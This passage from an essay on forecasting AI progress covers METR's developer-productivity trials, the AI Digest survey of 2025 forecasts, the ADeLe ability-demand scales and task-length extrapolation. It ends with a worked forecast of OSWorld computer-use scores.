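The size of the measured slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but every group of forecasters wrongly predicted a speedup. Although the programmers badly misjudged how much AI would help, they could tell fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts of how long each task would take with AI correlated at 0.64 with the actual times.

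In the trial's preliminary tests, AI agents working alone could often write the core of a solution, but left out important documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. In a human programmer, the ability to write difficult code would usually suggest the ability to write documentation as well, an inference much like the one from a feat to ordinary tasks.

However, the forecasters had other grounds for optimism. Becker and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which AI cut the time for programming tasks by 21% and 56%. The first figure comes from *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), a trial in which 96 Google engineers did a complex task of the kind found in large companies. The second comes from an experiment that used a very basic web server, which is unlike most professional programming. The average of the two is 38.5%, almost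 exactly the saving the experts predicted. They may have gone wrong by generalising from some programming jobs to others, rather than from olympiads.

METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than the slowdown. Its later results support that caution about the slowdown. In a second trial, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for programmers who returned from the first study (interval −38% to +9%) and by 4% for new recruits (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include no effect.

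These figures probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have deterred more people. The original forecast of 24% lies within the interval for returning programmers, so it may have been more accurate for the AI of late 2025 than for the AI they were using at the time.

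Self-reports remain much higher than anything these trials measured. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and found a median reported speed-up of 3 times, which would mean a time saving of 67%. The same people reported increases of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public output of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. The respondents' median forecast for March 2027 is a 2.5-fold gain in value. That forecast can be compared with the gains they report in later surveys, but not with their actual gains.

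### The AI Digest survey

At the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI, collected forecasts of that year's AI progress from 421 people. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI published an analysis of how the forecasts turned out.

| Quantity | At the time of forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
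| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real programming problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer errands) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

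OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still responding, which raised the starting figures to 71.7% for SWE-bench and 24% for FrontierMath. The starting revenue figure was also several months old. If the more optimistic respondents had started from the current figure of about $6.4 billion and expected it to triple, they would still have forecast only $19.2 billion.

The survey contains only two clear overpredictions, and neither is about ordinary competence. The forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on OSWorld, the benchmark closest to everyday office work. Some doubted that language models would cope with screenshots, not realising that a model could do many of the tasks without them. Changes to OSWorld's tasks during the year make the comparison imprecise, but nothing suggests that harder feats had led the forecasters to overestimate AI's ability to do simple computer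 work.

Forecasters also underestimated one serious risk. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, and it did. Many respondents had argued that AI would struggle to devise novel threats, but OpenAI's definition of high risk also covered giving substantial help to people with only basic training, which proved easier.

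*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found a different pattern in an earlier tournament. Across 69 resolved questions, forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks, overestimated growth in computing power and research papers, and perhaps slightly overestimated economic indicators. Prieto thought this was consistent with AI improving quickly on tests while its influence on the world lagged. He also doubted that some of the measures were relevant, since the supercomputers in one set of questions mostly run scientific simulations. Most of the questions closed before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they provide little evidence about adoption since then.

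### Rival explanations

If forecasters generally assumed that AI has a human-like general factor, they would expect feats too late and, once feats arrived, expect ordinary competence too early. The AI Digest survey is a rough test of this because the same respondents forecast both. They were almost exactly right about very hard mathematics but underestimated how well AI would do on simple computer errands. This is the opposite of what the assumption predicts, though the respondents followed AI closely and may have relied on the assumption less than most people do.

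The low forecasts for gold can be explained at least as well by forecasters underestimating investment. Christiano noted in 2022 that few people had put much effort into automated theorem proving and that there was almost no trend to extrapolate. Google DeepMind later devoted an enormous amount of computing to AlphaProof. A forecaster could have known exactly which problems suit machines and still not foreseen that a company would invest so much in them.

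Misjudged trends can explain more of the record, including the tournament's misses on reading and exam knowledge as well as mathematics, and the AI Digest respondents' misses on Cybench and revenue. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual tournament participants failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, partly because many questions, most of them not about AI, concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly. Forecasters also could not have extended a trend for the olympiad, because none existed in 2022.

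Slow adoption could explain why AI has affected the economy less than its test scores suggest, as Prieto's results hint. It can't explain the result of METR's first trial, because the programmers had the tools and usually used them when allowed. It is also hard to reconcile with AI revenue, which grew nearly fivefold in 2025, when forecasters had expected it to double or triple. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become impressive as fast as optimists predict but useful only as fast as sceptics predict, and notes that the revenue figures may contradict him.

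The AI's unreliability better explains the trial's result. Participants accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They also said that it lacked their unwritten knowledge of their projects. But a general-factor assumption could still explain why forecasters expected more reliable help. They may have reasoned, as they would about a person, that a system able to solve hard programming problems would rarely fail at easy ones. The outside experts weren't asked for their reasons, so the trial can't confirm this.

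### What the forecasters' reasons show

Forecasters' written reasons can reveal assumptions that aren't visible in their numerical forecasts. Hadshar's summary of the tournament teams' arguments includes impressive recent progress as a reason to expect advanced AI soon, and the possible failure of scaling laws (the regular improvements that come from larger models and more computing power) as a reason to doubt it. Teams that cited impressive progress may have judged it by how hard the tasks are for humans, but they could equally have meant that scores had risen quickly. None of the summarised arguments is that AI must learn ordinary tasks before it can perform feats.

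The AI Digest's respondents also gave little indication of whether they assumed a human-like general factor. Some who gave low forecasts for Cybench wrote that the benchmark was hard, without saying whether they meant for people or for AI. Others thought that companies would hesitate to publish high scores because such scores would look dangerous. Respondents who overestimated SWE-bench argued that coding suited the new reasoning models and that companies were working hard on that benchmark. A forecaster could hold these views about training and incentives while rejecting any human-like general factor.

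Epoch AI's analysis contains the clearest admission of error. Its author had expected the FrontierMath score to clearly exceed 50% by the end of 2025. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so one might have expected a model that could solve most of the graduate problems to score about 75%. The author later decided that these levels don't cleanly separate what AI can do from what it can't, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument. The forecast had applied premise 3, that tasks have the same order of difficulty for AI systems as for people, to problems within mathematics.

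The author also admitted overreacting when o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. Other respondents seem to have overreacted too, but less. Their median forecast was about 30% too low before o3 and about 10% too high afterwards. They had overestimated what a feat implied for later scores on the same benchmark, which is a much smaller extrapolation than from mathematics to email.

Among the forecasters who explained their reasoning, the bettor azsantosk came closest to stating the full inference, but didn't expect an AI that won the medal to have every other skill automatically. A game designer argued in the comments that, relative to contest mathematics, designing satisfying games was much harder for language models than for people. The bettor agreed about the direction of this difference but not its size, and thought that closing it would depend mainly on giving AI experience and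 feedback across many tasks.

The bettor azsantosk held the assumption but did not underestimate the feat. azsantosk believed that existing models already had good intuitions and that better search would turn these into solutions wherever a computer could check the result. Christiano, who had warned that human difficulty was a poor guide to which problems machines would solve, put the probability of the gold medal at less than 8%.

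## How to extrapolate from an AI feat

Christiano's low forecast for the olympiad gold shows that rejecting the human analogy isn't enough to produce a good forecast. A forecaster needs other evidence to replace it, mostly about the system, the task and other AI models.

### From a feat to a probability

The forecaster should first establish what was done and by what kind of system, including which problems it solved, how many attempts and how much computation it used, and who marked the answers. For computer use, *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes general and specialised models from agentic frameworks, which organise one or more models into a workflow, commonly with one model planning and another finding where to click. A framework's score measures the whole workflow, so someone who uses only the planning model may get much worse results. The forecaster has to rely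 on what developers disclose, which even the olympiad's organisers could not fully check in 2025.

A forecaster can also ask what made the feat tractable for a machine, and whether the target task shares those features. Checkable answers, plentiful examples and short duration all make a task easier to train on. METR notes that developers can run and score most benchmark tasks at little cost, so reinforcement learning easily raises scores on them. It expects real work in the same field to be harder. But after a feat it is easy to think of reasons why the task suited machines, and there is no tested rule for weighing them. The reasons can also go out of date, as when language models began to write reliable proofs without an automatic checker.

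A forecaster should look at how other AI models with similar mathematics scores have done at the target task, rather than at what else a medal-winning teenager can do. For each benchmark, Epoch AI publishes a curve showing the expected score of a model at any level of Epoch's capabilities index. It also publishes a separate index for mathematics. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model that scores 160 overall, but worse on other benchmarks. Judging it by mathematics alone would overestimate its general ability by 5 points, which was roughly equivalent to a doubling of METR's time horizon when Epoch AI launched the index. This method is harder to apply to a record-breaking system because few other models have similar scores, and adding models from earlier years will make mathematics and the target task look more closely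 linked than they are.

Similar models can show where a system is likely to rank, but the forecaster also needs to estimate how well it will perform, so the next step is to correct for the known gap between the two skills. In early 2025, for example, the gap between computer use and fields such as mathematics was a factor of 40 to 100 in task length. Gaps are hard to measure, and METR warns that its trends are fairly sensitive to the assumed lengths of the tasks. A single measurement also can't show how quickly a gap is closing.

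The next step is to discount for targeted training. If the developer prepared a system specially for the feat, the score of an unprepared version is a better guide to other tasks. On the 2025 olympiad problems, the public Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 13.3 points in MathArena's test and the specially prepared Gemini earned 35, though extra computation may explain part of the difference. Without scores for both versions, the forecaster has to rely on transfer experiments, which mostly use small models. Developers may also be training directly for the target task, which is a reason to expect progress on it regardless of the feat.

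Finally, the forecaster should name a test, a score and a deadline, and give the probability that AI will reach that score by then, preferably with probabilities for several other scores too. A claim like "AI will soon handle office work" is too vague to check. Even with a specific forecast, one outcome is weak evidence about whether a probability was reasonable, and the test may be a poor measure of the work the forecaster cares about.

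### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

The least precise step in this procedure is judging how similar two tasks are. ADeLe (annotated demand levels) is a method for making that comparison more systematic.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 scales for rating the demands of a question, from 0 for none to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two are atypicality and volume. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in sources such as textbooks and the internet. Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs to answer the question.

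GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks on these scales. Its agreement with the consensus of five people averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is usually considered good. Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 language models on the questions. They defined a model's ability on each scale as the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that had no higher demand on another scale.

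Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability rating of 4.3 in natural science. Adding more hard questions to the test would lower its average score but should barely change its ability rating. The rating also doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

For each language model, Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict success on new questions from the 18 demand ratings and a rating of how hard the answer was to guess. They measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that the prediction would be higher for a question the language model got right than for one it got wrong. Random guessing gives 0.5, and so does using the language model's average score, because every question then gets the same prediction.

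| Questions to predict | Average AUROC, weighted towards stronger models |
|---|---|
| New questions from tasks used in training | 0.84 |
| Questions from tasks left out of training | 0.81 |
| Questions from benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 |

The last row is the most relevant to extrapolating from a feat. The drop from the first row to the last was larger for reasoning models (0.05 to 0.11), and the 2025 gold medallists were reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues think the drop occurred mainly because their questions covered too few combinations of demands and too few questions were extremely hard. A language model fine-tuned to predict success from a question's text did as well as their method on familiar tasks but worse on new ones.

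Microsoft's *ADeLe* claims about 88% accuracy on new tasks for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The preprint gives these models AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks, so the 88% figure seems to be an AUROC mislabeled as accuracy. The two measures can differ a lot. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, so a predictor that always expected it to succeed would be 84% accurate but identify none of its failures.

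The first version of ADeLe can't predict whether a model that won an olympiad medal would follow up on an email. It covers only text, has few questions that demand social understanding, and has no scale for remembering something over several days or acting without being asked. It also predicts what an existing model can do, not when future models will be able to do more. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models have appeared since it developed this version. The team argues that a single dimension, such as task length or Epoch AI's index, has limited predictive power. That is plausible, though the team makes the argument in an essay that encourages other researchers to adopt ADeLe.

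### Extending a trend in task length

A trend in task length is cruder than ADeLe, but it can give a date. The forecaster takes the length of task models can complete now, doubles it once for each doubling time until the deadline, and compares the result with the length of the target task. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a revised set of tasks and estimated a long-run doubling time of 196 days, the same as before, though it kept the old estimates for the earliest models. Recent progress has been faster than this long-run rate.

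Soon after the 2025 olympiad, a commenter on an online forum argued that this method could have predicted gold. OpenAI's o3 model could complete 20-minute tasks 80% of the time. It had been public for about three months, and the commenter added six more because developers' unreleased models are ahead of their public ones. If task length doubled every three months, nine months of progress would raise it from 20 minutes to 160. Contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem, and gold required 83% of the points, so gold looked fairly likely.

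Another commenter objected that calling a result predictable afterwards leaves room to adjust the numbers until they fit. That is easy to do here. With a doubling time of four months, which was closer to the trend in software, the estimate is 95 minutes, barely above the 90 needed for an olympiad problem. Without the six months for unreleased progress, it is 40. METR also divides the time a task takes by the share of people who succeed, so an olympiad problem that a third of contestants solve would count as 270 minutes.

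A different starting point reverses the prediction. In May 2025, Gemini Deep Think scored about 50% on the United States olympiad. According to a critic in the same discussion, reaching 80% on tasks of the same length takes about two doublings. That would take six months at the original commenter's rate, but only two months had passed.

Someone else in the discussion said they had used METR's research to predict gold beforehand. Another participant asked what the best score on OSWorld, then about 45%, would be at the end of 2025. A reply using a four-month doubling time suggested more than 80%, depending on when developers released new models. The best verified score was 72.6%, according to Yutori. It came from a framework that could choose among ten attempts, and the best general model had 62.9%. The reply's estimate was too high, the opposite of the error the AI Digest's respondents had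 made.

The method also requires longer tasks to be harder for AI, which isn't always true. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* points out that AI can quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read. METR excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if, for most models, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. METR also found that price was no better a proxy for difficulty in one set of freelance programming jobs, where o1's success was not significantly related to what a job paid.

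People also expect a much higher success rate on ordinary tasks than the 50% used to measure this horizon. Suppose an employer wants a system to succeed 99% of the time at an errand that takes a person two minutes. With METR's formula and its usual slope of 0.6, the 50% horizon would have to be about 200 times as long as the errand, or nearly seven hours. If, as Toby Ord has suggested, a task is instead a chain of steps with the same risk of failure at each one, a horizon of about 2.3 hours would be enough. Both calculations assume that their formulas still hold at very high success rates, but a small share of unusual failures could make 99% unreachable.

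METR adds that its horizons are closer to the time a task would take a new hire or outside contractor than the time it would take an experienced employee. So a system with an eight-hour horizon may be unable to do a day's work that depends on knowing colleagues and past decisions.

### A forecast from August 2025

The best OSWorld scores a year after the 2025 olympiad provide a test of the whole procedure. Suppose a forecaster in August 2025 wants to predict the best verified score by 1 August 2026 for a general model that works through the screen and has no separate way to run code.

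In the feat, two experimental language models each wrote five correct proofs. The target task has some of the same advantages for machines, since most OSWorld errands are short and a script checks the result. However, XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) attributes the leading models' success mainly to extensive recordings of people using computers, which are much harder to find on the web than written mathematics.

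Results from other AI models suggest that skill in mathematics is a weak guide to computer use. OpenAI's o3 had set a record on FrontierMath, but it scored only 9.1% to 23.0% on OSWorld, depending on how many steps it was allowed. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest among the general models, at 43.9%. But XLANG Lab saw signs that better general training and reasoning help with computer use, so a forecaster should allow for some carryover.

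The 43.9% score already reflects the gap between the two skills, so the remaining step is to estimate how fast the score will rise. METR had found that computer-use horizons were growing at about the same rate as those in mathematics and software, which were doubling every two to six months. With a slope of 0.6, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. Claude 4 Sonnet's odds were 0.439/0.561, or 0.78. Three doublings would raise them to 4.7, or a success rate of 83%.

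| Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Forecast score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 72% |
| 4 months | 3 | 83% |
| 3 months | 4 | 90% |
| 2 months | 6 | 97% |

This treats all the errands as equally long. Allowing for their different lengths would lower the middle forecasts by a few points. Some errands might also be faulty, since XLANG Lab had just dealt with about 300 reported problems, and people had completed only 72% of the original tasks. Developers were clearly collecting data on computer use, and this targeted training is a reason to be confident here but not to treat the score as a measure of office work in general.

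A sensible forecast might have given a 75% chance of a score of at least 70%, a 45% chance of at least 80% and a 10% chance of at least 90%. On 1 August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% and Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4%, according to Yutori. The same arithmetic works for systems that can run code. The best framework in early August 2025 scored 60.8%, which three doublings would raise to 90%, and the best a year later scored 90.2%.

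Such a close match is partly luck. Choosing reasonable assumptions is also easier when the outcome is known, though METR had published its estimates before the forecast date. Epoch AI later found that about 10% of the tasks had serious errors, and that the benchmark's creators kept changing the instructions, so the scores from the two years aren't strictly comparable. About 15% of the tasks need only typed commands, and a further 30% can be done largely with short programs, so some of the improvement may be in programming rather than in using a screen.

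The forecaster did not use the olympiad gold in the calculation. It could have made them slightly more confident that progress would continue, but they would have reached almost the same numbers without knowing about it.

The human analogy would also have worked fairly well. Someone who used it in August 2025 to predict that models would soon do simple errands as well as people would have been right, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 72.1% in March 2026, about level with people. They would have been wrong to think that a gold-medal model already could. This example shows that the procedure can give a usable number and date, but it is weak evidence that the procedure beats the analogy. A better test would be a task that few developers are training for.

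Predicting performance on longer tasks is harder. OSWorld 2.0's tasks typically take people about 48 times as long as the original OSWorld tasks. METR's formula predicts that Claude Opus 5, which scored 83.4% on the original tasks, would complete about 15% of the new ones. Snorkel AI reports that the model completed 44% at its highest effort setting and 33% at medium effort. If 10% of the original tasks were impossible, the model's score on the valid ones would be about 93%, and the prediction would rise to about 31%.

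Human time may also exaggerate how much harder the longer tasks are for a model. *OSWorld2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) reports that its tasks require an average of 318 actions from Claude Opus 4.7, compared with about 30 in the original benchmark. That is about eleven times as many actions, while the human time is 48 times as long.

To extend this forecast to following up on an email, a forecaster would need one more correction, for the ability to notice several days later that no reply has come. The original OSWorld doesn't measure this ability, because its tasks end within minutes. Until someone does measure it, the forecaster should give a wide range of dates.

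### When systems still fail at simple things

The same reasoning helps forecasters avoid the opposite mistake of thinking a specialised feat is distant because AI systems still fail at simple tasks. They should ask whether the feat requires what the systems are failing at.

In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a system has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four unnamed abilities, and a task demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail, but only because it has 2 on the second ability and needs 4. Its low level on the first ability doesn't matter, because the task doesn't use that ability. A developer who raised only the second ability could produce a system that succeeds at this task and still fails at many simpler ones. AlphaProof, for example, could solve olympiad problems without the abilities needed to read email.

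If the feat does require the missing ability, the forecaster should ask whether something else could replace it. In chess, fast search replaced the pattern recognition that human champions rely on. The replacement can also be another model. In OSWorld results that Yutori reproduces, o3 scored at most 23.0% alone but 51.0% when paired with Jedi-7B, a small model that finds items on the screen. A forecaster who saw only the first score might have concluded that o3 was bad at planning computer tasks, when much of its trouble was finding where to click.

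The trend in performance at a feat is the best guide to when AI will achieve it, but there may not be one. Christiano found almost none for olympiad mathematics in 2022. In that case, the forecaster can estimate separately the chance that a developer will make a serious attempt and the chance that the attempt will succeed. If there is a 50% chance that a developer will invest heavily within four years, and a 40% chance that the investment would succeed, the chance of success by this route is 20%. The forecaster should then add the chance that a general-purpose model will manage the feat without a dedicated effort. Estimating the chances separately makes it harder to overlook a large investment like the one Google DeepMind later made in AlphaProof, but both probabilities are still guesses, and companies seldom announce such projects in advance.

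The correction can go too far, because some feats remain out of reach, at least for a time, despite search and heavy investment. AlphaProof solved only about a fifth of past olympiad combinatorics problems even with enormous computation, and neither gold-level model solved the hardest problem in 2025. Before giving a high probability to a narrow feat, a forecaster should look for partial success on easier versions, an easy way to check answers, and a large supply of practice problems. The forecaster should also consider simple failures in any skill the feat depends on. A model that often loses track of a condition halfway through a short proof will probably do so in a long one, however good its ideas are.
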